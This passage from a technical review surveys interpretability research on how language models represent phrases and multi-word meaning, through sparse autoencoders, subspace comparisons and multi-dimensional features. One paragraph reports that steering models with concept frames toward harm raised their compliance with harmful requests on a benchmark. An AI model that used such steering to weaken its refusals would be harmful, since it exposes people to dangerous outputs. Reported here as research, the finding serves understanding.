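If, after "happy", the teacher gives "birthday" a probability of 30% and "child" 2%, the small model learns to give them the same probabilities, whichever word comes next in the text.

The report's wording suggests that the two smaller models had the same teacher, though it does not name one. It mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", so the 9B model's teacher was probably Gemma-2-27B, which Google trained from scratch. The two smaller models also share a tokenizer and were trained on the same kinds of web documents, code and scientific articles. If they arrange phrase features alike, the similarity may come from a common teacher, which would weaken any inference to language models in general.

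Distillation directly constrains only a model's output, so two students could match the same teacher with different internal representations. It also can't be the only cause of similar feature groups, because Lan and colleagues found them between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-1-2B, and Google appears to have introduced distillation for models of this size only with Gemma 2. No one has made that comparison for phrases. Repeating the experiment on Gemma 3 would not remove the possible effect of distillation, because *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar recipe that also uses it.

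There is better evidence for universality at the level of individual features, from two studies that don't depend on comparing two sizes of one model family. Wang, Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2025) used SAEs to compare transformers with Mambas, language models that carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention, and found that most features were similar in the two. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, built on Lan and colleagues' approach to look for shared features in models trained independently on different languages.

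Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a growing body of research in which models trained on different data, or even on different types of data, develop similar representations. This research makes it more likely that two Gemma models represent some phrases alike, but Son and colleagues' scores do not measure whether they do.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the phrase experiment. The whole-layer result is better supported, since Lan and colleagues obtained a score of 0.70 for a middle pair of layers in the same two models, close to Son and colleagues' peak of 0.73.

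### Experiments that would repair the design

A better experiment would start by selecting features for how they respond to context. "Happy hour", a period of cheap drinks in a bar, combines an emotion word with a time word and means something that neither word does. Researchers could record which features are active at "hour" in three kinds of text:

| Text before "hour" | What it controls for |
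|---|---|
| "happy", forming the phrase | the target |
| "last" or "next" | features that respond to "hour" in any company |
| "They were happy. An", with the two words in separate sentences | features that only register that "happy" came earlier |

A feature for the phrase should be much more active in the target text than in the other two. It could still encode only the relevant sense of "hour", so the researchers would also need to check whether it responds to other descriptions of cheap drinks in a bar. They should select the features on one set of texts and pair them between models on another, with enough examples of each phrase to make the correlations reliable.

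The phrase group would then need comparison groups of the same size from the same layers. The most important is a random sample of equally well-matched pairs, the control that Lan and colleagues suggest for single concepts. A second would contain features that respond to the same final words regardless of context, and a third would mix features for the separate emotion and time words. If the phrase group scores no higher than these, its score is not evidence of phrase-level encoding.

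Before computing the scores, the researchers could subtract each concept's average vector from its features. In the emotion and time example, this would lower the mixed group's score from 0.5 to about 0, because only the unrelated scatter would remain. For phrases, they could subtract the average for all phrases with the same final word, so the score would no longer reflect a simple contrast between "hour" and "day".

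They would also have to report the number of features, directions and shuffles, and add RSA or a nearest-neighbour comparison. One pair of concepts is too few, as Son and colleagues acknowledge. Their appendix plots six pairs. Testing all six as phrases, in both word orders and at layers chosen in advance, would show whether the emotion and time pair is typical.

Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B would be a convenient first choice of models. They use the same tokenizer, as the method requires, and both have public SAEs, but they do not appear to share a teacher. Models from different developers would test universality more strongly, but researchers would then have to match features by whole words or phrases, because two tokenizers may split "happy hour" in different places.

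## Linear subspaces spanned by several token positions

Son and colleagues selected features by word and left open whether the vectors at several positions jointly encode a phrase's meaning. Researchers can study this directly, without an SAE, by examining the linear subspace spanned by the activation vectors at several positions.

### From several vectors to one subspace

Suppose a phrase has $T$ tokens. Researchers stack the vectors at its positions into a matrix $X$, one row per position, and apply the same decomposition that SVCCA uses:

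$$X = U S V^T$$

The columns of $V$ are orthogonal directions in activation space. The singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ on the diagonal of $S$ measure how far the phrase's vectors extend along each direction. At most $T$ are nonzero. For a longer text, researchers usually keep only the first $k$ directions, which capture a share $(s_1^2 + \dots + s_k^2)/(s_1^2 + \dots + s_T^2)$ of the vectors' total squared length.

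Two subspaces can be compared by their principal angles, a measure from numerical analysis that *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) applies to weather forecasts. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $A^T B$. A common summary is the average squared cosine:

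$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(A^T B), \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if the two are at right angles.

For example, let the vectors be (1, 0, 0) for "child", (0, 1, 0) for "happy" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "cheerful". "Happy child" and "cheerful child" then span two planes in three dimensions, with

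$$A^T B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The angles are 0° and 53°, so the overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, which is about what chance would produce. *Keep It CALM* (2026) points out that random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $k/d$, which here is 0.67. One angle is 0° because two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random planes would have an expected overlap of 0.0009, so a score of 0.68 would be far above chance.

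SVCCA averages the cosines of principal angles across paired features. Principal angles between the subspaces spanned by two texts' tokens can be computed without pairing, but both texts have to go through the same model.

### Sentences as sets of word vectors

Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2017) treated sentences as subspaces before today's language models existed. *Representing Sentences as Low-Rank Subspaces* used static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. In 53,396 sentences averaging about ten words, four directions per sentence captured about 80% of the word vectors' squared length. The best four directions for any ten vectors capture at least 40%, so the word vectors lay closer to a four-dimensional subspace than that minimum requires.

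Mu and colleagues then scored the similarity of sentences by the principal angles between their four-dimensional subspaces. They compared this score with one based on the average of each sentence's word vectors, using 19 datasets of human similarity ratings. With GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, the subspace score agreed better with the ratings on 17 datasets, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.13 higher on average.

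A linear span can preserve meaning that an average loses. But it does not record word order, so the method rates "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as identical.

### Words as ordered frames

Order can matter even within a word. The Gemma 2 tokenizer splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into the same two tokens in reverse, so the two words have the same span and average. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2025) propose that language models represent a word as a frame, an ordered sequence of linearly independent vectors (none is a linear combination of the others).

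The vectors come from the model's output vocabulary. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final vector $h$ by a fixed vector $u(y)$ for each possible token $y$, and the result is that token's logit. A word made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_t$ has the frame

$$W = \big(u(w_1), \dots, u(w_t)\big)$$

Frames $A$ and $B$, with $t_1$ and $t_2$ tokens, have the correlation

$$\rho(A, B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t_1 t_2}} \sum_{j=1}^{\min(t_1, t_2)} a_j^T M\, b_j$$

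where $M$ rescales the space so that unrelated concepts are roughly at right angles. The formula compares first token with first token, second with second, and so on. If "ad" and "mit" are unrelated, "admit" and "mitad" have a correlation of about 0, although their spans are identical.

Comparing token by token causes a different problem when one phrase has an extra word at the start. For "happy child" and "very happy child", the formula compares "happy" with "very" and "child" with "happy". If the three words are unrelated, the correlation is again about 0, even though the first phrase's span lies inside the second's.

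A concept is also a frame. For "vegetarian", Valois and colleagues take words that share the concept, such as "meatless" and "herbivore", add up their frames position by position and find the frame closest to the sum. For a contrast such as "woman" minus "man", they find the frame closest to the difference between two concept frames. The word groups come from Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that links synonyms across languages, and yield over 100,000 concepts. In most of the models, less than 1% of WordNet's entries are single tokens, so a method limited to single tokens would miss nearly all of them.

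To check independence, they counted the independent vectors in each entry's frame for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. They report that the vectors were all independent for 99.8% of words. This was less often true of entries with five or more tokens, mostly compounds and expressions, especially in Phi 3. But two to four vectors chosen at random from a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always be independent too. The check therefore shows that frames can describe words, but gives little reason to think that models use them.

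In another check, words correlated positively with the frames of their own concepts, while random frames did not. Part of this correlation follows from the method, because each word contributes to its concept's frame. Even four vectors of equal length at right angles to one another each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average. A test using words left out of the concept's calculation would be fairer.

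### Guiding text with concept frames

Valois and colleagues also use concept frames to influence what a model generates. At each step, the method takes the model's $k$ most likely next tokens as candidates. For each candidate, it forms a frame from the model's last few final vectors and correlates that frame with the target concept. It then picks the candidate with the highest correlation. For example, if the candidates after "I like" are "beef", "football" and "fruits", and the target concept is "vegetarian", the method should pick "fruits".

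In Llama 3.1 70B, unguided text correlated more with "man" than with "woman", and more with "white" than with "black". Choosing among three candidate tokens at each step brought the difference between "man" and "woman" close to zero, and choosing among two or more reversed the difference between "white" and "black". These results are weak evidence about the content of the text, because the method selects tokens to raise the same correlation that is used to measure its effect. When the number of candidates, $k$, was large, the text became incoherent.

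A benchmark of 500 harmful requests provides a more independent measure. On average, nine models complied with 66% of requests without guidance, 71% when single-token vectors guided them towards harm and away from safety, and 77% when frames did. The scoring checked only for refusal phrases and repetition loops, not whether an answer was useful. Frames also had opposite effects on the two models in Son and colleagues' experiment, raising compliance from 30% to 55% in Gemma-2-9B but lowering it from 55% to 51% in Gemma-2-2B.

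None of this shows how a model represents words in the residual stream. Vocabulary vectors are the same in every text, so "bank" has one vector whether it follows "river" or "savings". The only contextual activations the method uses are those after the last layer. Kaplan and colleagues' results on words split into several tokens suggest that earlier layers work differently, with the model assembling the word at its last token.

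### Word order in contextual vectors

Because of attention, contextual activations can distinguish sentences that contain the same words. Suppose each noun's vector has four numbers. The first two identify the word, the third marks a noun at the start of a sentence as the likely subject, and the fourth marks a noun after the verb as the likely object. Leaving out "bites", the vectors are:

| Sentence | Vector at "dog" | Vector at "man" | Average |
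|---|---|---|---|
| "dog bites man" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| "man bites dog" | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The averages are identical, but the planes share only one direction and are otherwise at right angles, so their overlap is 0.5. A span of contextual vectors can therefore keep order information that averaging removes, provided the model has encoded it in the individual vectors.

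*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the vectors for ordinary text and for shuffled text lie in separate regions of activation space. But shuffling also turns text into nonsense, so the separation may reflect that rather than information about who did what to whom.

The passive voice provides a stricter test. "The man was bitten by the dog" has the meaning of "the dog bit the man" but the noun order of "the man bit the dog". If spans capture meaning, the passive sentence's span should overlap more with the span of "the dog bit the man". In the example above, the spans would fail this test because the model marks whichever noun comes first as the likely subject.

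A span also loses the strength of each direction, so a faint trace of "happy" can count as much as the main content of "child". It loses sign as well, because a vector and its opposite span the same line. If a model represents "hot" and "cold" as vectors pointing in opposite directions, their spans are identical.

### Length and shared directions

Longer texts span more dimensions, which raises the overlap expected by chance. When overlap is divided by the smaller subspace's dimension, the expected overlap of two random subspaces is the larger dimension divided by $d$. In Gemma-2-2B, that is 0.0009 for two phrases of two tokens each, but 0.22 for a two-token phrase and a 500-token passage. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) also divides by the smaller dimension, and notes that a subspace contained in a larger one then scores 1. A phrase could therefore match a long passage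 perfectly without having the same meaning. Keeping the same number of directions for every text avoids this problem but discards more of the longer texts.

Some directions are common to almost all texts. In many models, the first token, often a start-of-text marker, has extremely large activations that are much the same regardless of what follows. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) attributes the collapse of a text's vectors into a few dominant directions in the middle layers mainly to these activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the first token's vector becomes highly consistent across inputs. If two four-dimensional spans in Gemma-2-2B shared only this direction, their overlap would be at least 0.25, more than a hundred times the value for random subspaces.

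Researchers can leave out the first position and remove directions that many unrelated texts share, but the method of removal matters. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3. Subtracting the same vector from a sentence and its paraphrase made the two look much more alike in early layers, where neither had much of that vector in it, because the subtraction gave both a new direction in common. For instance, subtracting the same unit vector from two unit vectors, when all three are at right angles to each other, raises the cosine between the two from 0 to 0.5. Removing only the part of each vector that lies along the unwanted direction avoids this error.

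### The subspaces that texts use in Llama 3 8B

In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, the pseudonymous user tailcalled (2024) compared the subspaces of whole texts. Tailcalled ran a text through Meta's Llama 3 8B, stacked the vectors from every layer and position into one matrix, and decomposed it. Tailcalled then restricted the model so that each layer could add to the residual stream only along the top $n$ directions. The text's subspace was the smallest one with which the model assigned the text at least as high a probability as it did without the restriction.

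These subspaces were large. A short passage on the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, and the largest subspace among the four texts had 3,329. The subspace for the meaning-of-life passage retained some of its topic. Without a prompt, the model usually produced maths problems, but when restricted to those 1,886 dimensions it wrote broken sentences about being happy.

If two texts use $a$ and $b$ of $d$ dimensions and choose them at random, they should share about

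$$\frac{ab}{d} = \frac{1886 \times 3329}{4096} \approx 1{,}533$$

dimensions, in the case of the smallest and largest subspaces. For all pairs of the four texts, this rule predicted the measured overlap to within about 1%.

The result is evidence against large blocks of directions that texts share for grammar or general meaning. If these two texts both used the same 500 directions and the rest were random, they would share about 1,590 directions, 4% more than the rule predicts. But a shared block of 50 directions would raise the overlap by only 0.3%, too little to notice, so the experiment can't rule out small semantic subspaces.

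In a larger check, tailcalled found the subspaces of 1,291 texts that the model had generated without a prompt, and estimated how many texts used each direction. The share ranged from about half of the texts for the least-used direction to nearly all of them for the most-used ones, so no direction seemed to be limited to a few subjects. If the texts used directions at random, the shares would differ by only a few percentage points, so the texts probably do have some directions in common, despite the post's title.

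The four original texts concern the meaning of life, relativity, a message to colleagues and French vocabulary. No two are alike in meaning, so the experiment can't show whether related texts overlap more than unrelated ones. It also pools all layers, although a direction may have different uses in different layers, and it counts weak and strong directions equally. The post describes the finding as "kind of a null result". It suggests superposition as one possible explanation, which could mean that any large subspace includes part of almost everything.

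### Baselines for related texts

Random subspaces are the usual baseline. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, compares the overlap between subspaces in a Llama model with that of 1,000 random pairs of the same dimension. For texts, this baseline is too easy to beat, because any two real texts share the directions common to all text. A convincing comparison needs control texts from the same model and layer, with the same number of directions:

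| Text compared with "The dog bit the man" | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "The cup held the tea" | overlap between sentences of the same form and length |
| "The man bit the dog" | overlap due to shared words |
| "The man was bitten by the dog" | overlap due to meaning, with the nouns reversed |
| "A terrier sank its teeth into the postman" | overlap due to meaning, with few shared words |

A higher overlap for the last two sentences than for the first two would be evidence for a shared semantic subspace. With only a few sentences, the result could depend on the choice of examples, so researchers should also repeat the measurement on different samples. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) does this for the subspaces of different model behaviours, and uses matched prompts to reduce similarities due to format. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which compares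 how a model represents the same answers in two languages, adds subspaces from independently trained models as a baseline.

### A subspace that paraphrases share

Recent work on paraphrases mostly represents each sentence by a single vector, so it doesn't compare spans. Even these single vectors are far from identical for paraphrases, with an average angle of 44° in *LAG-XAI* (2026), or a cosine of about 0.72.

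Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, looked for the directions along which paraphrases differ least. They reduced each sentence's vector to 128 numbers and took the difference $\Delta_i$ between the vectors of each of $N$ pairs of paraphrases. They then computed

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i \Delta_i^T$$

The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the directions that change least when the wording changes. Using 20 of them, Grant and Wang retrieved facts from the CounterFact dataset with 85.3% accuracy in GPT-2. They compared this with LEACE, a method that normally erases a concept from activations. Retrieval using all dimensions of the vectors left by LEACE was 43.1% accurate. Across eight models, the 20 directions outperformed LEACE by an average of 17.1 percentage points.

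The stable directions affect the output less than those that vary with wording. In nine models, removing the coordinates that varied most between paraphrases changed the output 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as removing control coordinates with similar overall variability. Since a model has to produce particular words, its output may depend heavily on wording.

Grant and Wang use the same 20 directions for every sentence, and facts differ in their coordinates along those directions. A subspace of that size would be far too small to show up in the Llama 3 experiment. Their result is evidence that a model can have a shared semantic subspace, but it does not show whether the meaning was spread over several positions, because they represent each sentence as one vector.

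## Features that need several dimensions at one position

Representing a single token such as "March" can take several dimensions, while representing a phrase may take only one. Evidence for multi-dimensional features is therefore a reason to study groups of directions, but it is relevant to multi-token meaning only if a group also represents the meaning a phrase has beyond that of its individual words.

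### When several directions make one feature

Any two directions span a plane, even if they are unrelated. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that excludes such pairs. It defines a feature as a function that assigns a point with $d_f$ coordinates to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if rotating and shifting the coordinates can divide them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

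Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of places. Their example of parts that are never active together is dog breeds, since each breed could have its own direction. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. When the horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical one must be zero, so the two are not independent, and rotating the circle does not make them so.

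Real activations fit such definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues use two scores:

$$S(f) = \min_{R}\, I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the lowest mutual information between a feature's two parts across all rotations $R$. Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other. For a two-dimensional feature, the mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

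To find candidates, the researchers grouped SAE decoder vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored two-dimensional slices of the result. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, one places the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. These three groups, which the researchers had noticed by eye, ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the combined score. It is unclear whether the other high-scoring groups are features that nobody has interpreted yet. Weekdays and months also form circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

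### Calendar arithmetic

A circle suits calendar arithmetic because adding days becomes a rotation. With seven days, moving two days forward is a turn of about 103°. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", along with similar prompts for months:

| Model | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
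| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B are a real example of Son and colleagues' point that similar arrangements need not have similar effects.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers fitted a plane in which the vectors at the day name lie close to a regular circle. They then moved a vector's position in this plane from one day to another and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. If the position moves from Monday to Thursday, a model that uses the circle should answer "two days from Monday" with "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday".

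In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. Because the averaging removes anything else the vector contains about the day, the result shows that the plane is enough to determine the answer, though the model may also use other information when it runs normally.

At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, moving the point in the plane from the SAE features also raised the new answer's logit above the old one's, by 2.01 on average compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When the researchers applied both planes two layers earlier, the SAE plane gave a margin of 2.32, while the fitted plane left the two logits about equal. The SAE plane is therefore less likely to be an artefact of fitting one layer.

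### Phrases between the days

An SAE can describe seven fixed points with one feature per day, so they do not require a circle. The plane is more useful when a phrase refers to a time between two days. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the point for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday.

Several words therefore contribute to one point, and their combined meaning appears as a small shift within a plane. An SAE with one feature per day might describe "very early on Monday" as mostly Monday with a little Sunday, and neither label would mention the time of day. The evidence is limited to plots of a few similar phrases, without a test of whether the model uses the shift.

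### Features that are active together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, found groups of SAE features that share a meaning in this way in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. They looked for features that are often active on the same token, using the score

$$J(i, j) = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

where $A_i$ is the set of tokens on which feature $i$ is active. If one feature is active on 100 tokens, another on 50 and both on 30, the score is 30/120, or 0.25. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features.

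The group of features most relevant to phrases, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, is active on "of" in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". One feature is active in every case, and the others indicate the amount. On "many of", the features for "some of" and "all of" are both active, but the one for "some of" is stronger. On "almost all of", the feature for "all of" is stronger. The token is always "of", so the difference must come from the words before it. The ratio of the two activations indicates the amount, so a researcher who studies one feature at a time could miss it.

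Such groups may partly reflect the limits of small dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues compared seven SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 49,152 features. As the dictionary grew, features were active together less often and the groups became smaller. A sparser SAE for the same Gemma layer, with about 22 active features per token instead of 80, separated the amounts more sharply. A larger or sparser dictionary might have a separate feature for "many of".

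The Gemma examples come from a manual search of groups of five to seven features, so they don't show how common such groups are. The grouping can also miss related features. A group for number words in layer 0 covers "two" to "ten" but leaves out a feature for "one", which is rarely active at the same time as the others.

Clarke and colleagues found a group of eight features in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that arranges the weekdays in a ring. No attention has acted at that point, so the ring cannot depend on other tokens, which makes it a clear case of a multi-dimensional feature with no multi-token meaning. One of the eight looks like a second feature for "Tuesday" when examined alone, but within the group it marks day names that have no space before them.

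### Why an SAE splits one feature into many

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons why a standard SAE may use many features for one multi-dimensional concept, a problem known as feature splitting. The first is geometric. Suppose the concept's activations fill part of a $d$-dimensional subspace at a distance $t$ from the origin, and the SAE can use only $k$ features for it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep every reconstruction error below $\varepsilon$, the number of features $N$ must satisfy

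$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is at least $d$, a set of $d$ directions is enough.

An SAE can approximate points on a circle of radius 1 with one active feature at a time. Because SAE activations can't be negative, $N$ evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to $\sin(180°/N)$. Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 features, and below 0.05 takes 63. If two features can be active at once, four directions at right angles reproduce every point exactly. The number of features needed can grow faster in more dimensions. For a six-dimensional concept with two active features, halving the permitted error quadruples the lower bound on that number.

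This argument assumes that the activations vary continuously. The seven weekdays alone need only seven features, however small the permitted error. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" fit the assumption better because they can fall anywhere between two days.

The second reason is the sparsity penalty, at least in SAEs that penalize the sum of the activations. Suppose the loss is half the squared error plus the sum of the activations, and the vector is (3, 4). With only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best activations are 2 and 3, for a loss of 1 + 5 = 6. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) allows a single activation of 4, for a loss of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. The new direction lowers the loss even though the first two already span the plane.

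The "happy child" feature entered the miniature dictionary in much the same way. The pressure that gives common phrases their own features can therefore also fill a dictionary with near-duplicates. An extra direction helps interpretation only if the combination it represents has a recognisable meaning.

Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments suggest that SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active also split features, though their proof about the penalty does not cover these SAEs. When they cut the total number of active features from 64 to 32 on synthetic data, the number of features that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional concept rose from about 32 to 647, while the number for a four-dimensional concept stayed near eight.

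### Dictionaries made of subspaces

One remedy is to make each dictionary entry a small subspace and limit the number of active groups instead of the number of active features. *Group SAEs* do this with the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_g \|f_g\|_2$$

where $f_g$ contains the activations of the features in group $g$. If (3, 4) are the activations of one group, its length is 5 however the axes are turned, so a diagonal direction no longer has an advantage.

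In practice, this did not prevent splitting. *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, a forum post by one of Engels's co-authors, describes tests on synthetic data with 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions. Ordinary SAEs split the circles, and doubling the dictionary size roughly doubled the number of features per circle. At first, SAEs with groups of two features learned the same direction twice within a group. An extra penalty fixed this, but several groups still covered the same circle.

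At layer 7 of GPT-2, the grouped features were often related in meaning, but the SAE still needed many of them for the weekday and month planes. The post also notes that success is hard to measure, because a group of related features may be several correlated one-dimensional features instead of one multi-dimensional feature.

Dalili and Mahdavi report better results at the same layer with their subspace-aware SAE, called SASA. It has groups of six features, keeps the 20 groups with the largest activations at each token, and uses another penalty to let a group occupy fewer than six dimensions. They compared it with three ordinary SAE designs, using dictionaries of equal size:

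| Measure on GPT-2 small | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption in families of related words (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption means that a concept's main features are weak or inactive and other features represent it instead. The families include weekdays, countries and colours. The test of identifying family members probably favours groups, because it allowed at most six ordinary features per family, and an SAE with one feature per month would need twelve.

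Group size also matters. With groups of two, SASA's family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the rate for the best ordinary SAE. This may help explain why the pairs in the forum post gave disappointing results.

The groups can also change what a model writes. In some prompts, removing the subspace of one month group lowered the combined probability Mistral 7B gave to month names from 86% to 41%. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised the probability from 6% to 79%, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These tests concern families of words, so they do not show that a group can represent a phrase.

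The evidence from images is broader. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun apply the same principle to the image model DINOv3, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and the older classifier InceptionV1. In DINOv3, most of about 32,000 concepts used only two to four of the 16 dimensions available in each block. They link this low number to the three dimensions of the scenes in the images, so it may not hold for text.

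One block in DINOv3 is active across an arch, and its coordinates change gradually from the bottom of the arch to the top. Similarly, one subspace could be active at several tokens in a phrase, with different coordinates at each. But Fel and colleagues report no tests on language models, and they doubt that block sparsity suits every domain.

### Dividing the space without labels

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the activation space into subspaces without an SAE or labeled concepts. It starts from the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". A model can store such alternatives in one subspace with little interference, and keep independent information, such as the token's position, in an orthogonal subspace.

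Their method, neighbor distance minimization, rotates each activation vector $h_n$ with a matrix $R$ and cuts the result into $S$ blocks of coordinates, $\hat{h}_n^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{h}_n^{(S)}$. It then adjusts the rotation so that each vector has a close neighbour in every block:

$$\min_{R}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{m \ne n} \big\|\hat{h}_n^{(s)} - \hat{h}_m^{(s)}\big\|_2, \qquad \hat{h}_n = R\,h_n$$

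To see why this works, imagine 1,000 vectors that each encode one of 100 tokens and one of 100 positions, all equally likely. If one block contains the token and another the position, each token and each position occurs in about ten vectors, so almost every vector has an exact match in each block. If both blocks mix token and position, two vectors match only if they share both. There are 10,000 combinations, so about nine in ten vectors have no exact match.

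The blocks start small, with 32 dimensions each in GPT-2 small. During training, the method merges blocks that still share a lot of information. In toy models with known groups of features, it recovered the groups almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn then tested the method on two circuits that earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2 small. One completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In five tests, Huang and Hahn chose a piece of information that a circuit uses, such as the starting year. They replaced one block at a time with its value from a prompt where that information was different. If the effects on the answer are $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_S$, the Gini coefficient measures how concentrated they are:

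$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\Delta_i - \Delta_j|}{2S \sum_i \Delta_i}$$

It is 0 if all blocks have the same effect, and 0.9 if one block out of ten has all of it.

In the test with years, replacing one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, while no other block lowered it by more than about five. Across all five tests, including versions adjusted for block size and variance, the average coefficient was 0.71. The average was 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE features, and at most 0.38 for those from principal components or a random rotation.

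Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same tests that produced the 0.71, which probably inflates that score. But 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56, the best score among 13 SAE clusterings.

This result supports groups of directions more strongly than Son and colleagues' similarity scores do, because it comes from interventions. But the blocks separate kinds of information, such as the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. "Emotions" and "time" would probably be sets of values within one or more of these blocks, so the result does not show that each concept has its own subspace.

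### A block for the current unit

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took the part of an activation vector that falls in it, searched about 1.2 million other activations for similar parts, and looked for what the matching texts had in common. They found eleven blocks after the fifth layer of GPT-2 small. One, with 128 dimensions, usually encodes the current token. In "for a while", its content at "for" and "a" matched other texts with those words, but at "while" it matched texts with the whole phrase.

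They conclude that this block represents the current semantic unit, which can be one token or several. This is the finding about multi-dimensional features most relevant to Son and colleagues' claim, because the block puts single words and a phrase in the same subspace, at one position, even though the method received no information about phrases. Other blocks at that layer track the exact current token and the previous one, so a model can represent a phrase without losing the words in it.

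But "for a while" is only one example, and it is a common fixed phrase. Since the matching texts contain the same words, the block could be representing a familiar sequence of tokens instead of its meaning. A better test would be whether "for some time" is closer to "for a while" in this block than "after a while" is. The researchers also did not report how often the block groups tokens into phrases.

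The results for names are harder to explain as a familiar sequence of tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, one 256-dimensional block matched a person's first name with other first names. Once enough of the name had appeared to identify the person, the block matched it with the names of other people in the same field, such as economists. The names differ, so the match must depend on information the model has learned about the people.

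An intervention suggests that the model uses this block. Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and asked for the field again. Qwen repeated the false field about 60% of the time. When they replaced the block with its value from a prompt about an invented person, Qwen always repeated the false field, as if the real one were no longer available. In Gemma-2-2B, some blocks also affected only the learned answer or only the one in the prompt.

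The researchers replaced the block at every position at once, so the intervention does not show where in the name the model combines the tokens. The block also takes up a sixth of the model's 1,536 dimensions, so it may contain other information about the person or the text. Names are also a favourable case, because a model can learn facts about a particular person. Huang and Hahn did not test free combinations such as "happy child".

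## Sparse autoencoders trained on more than one token

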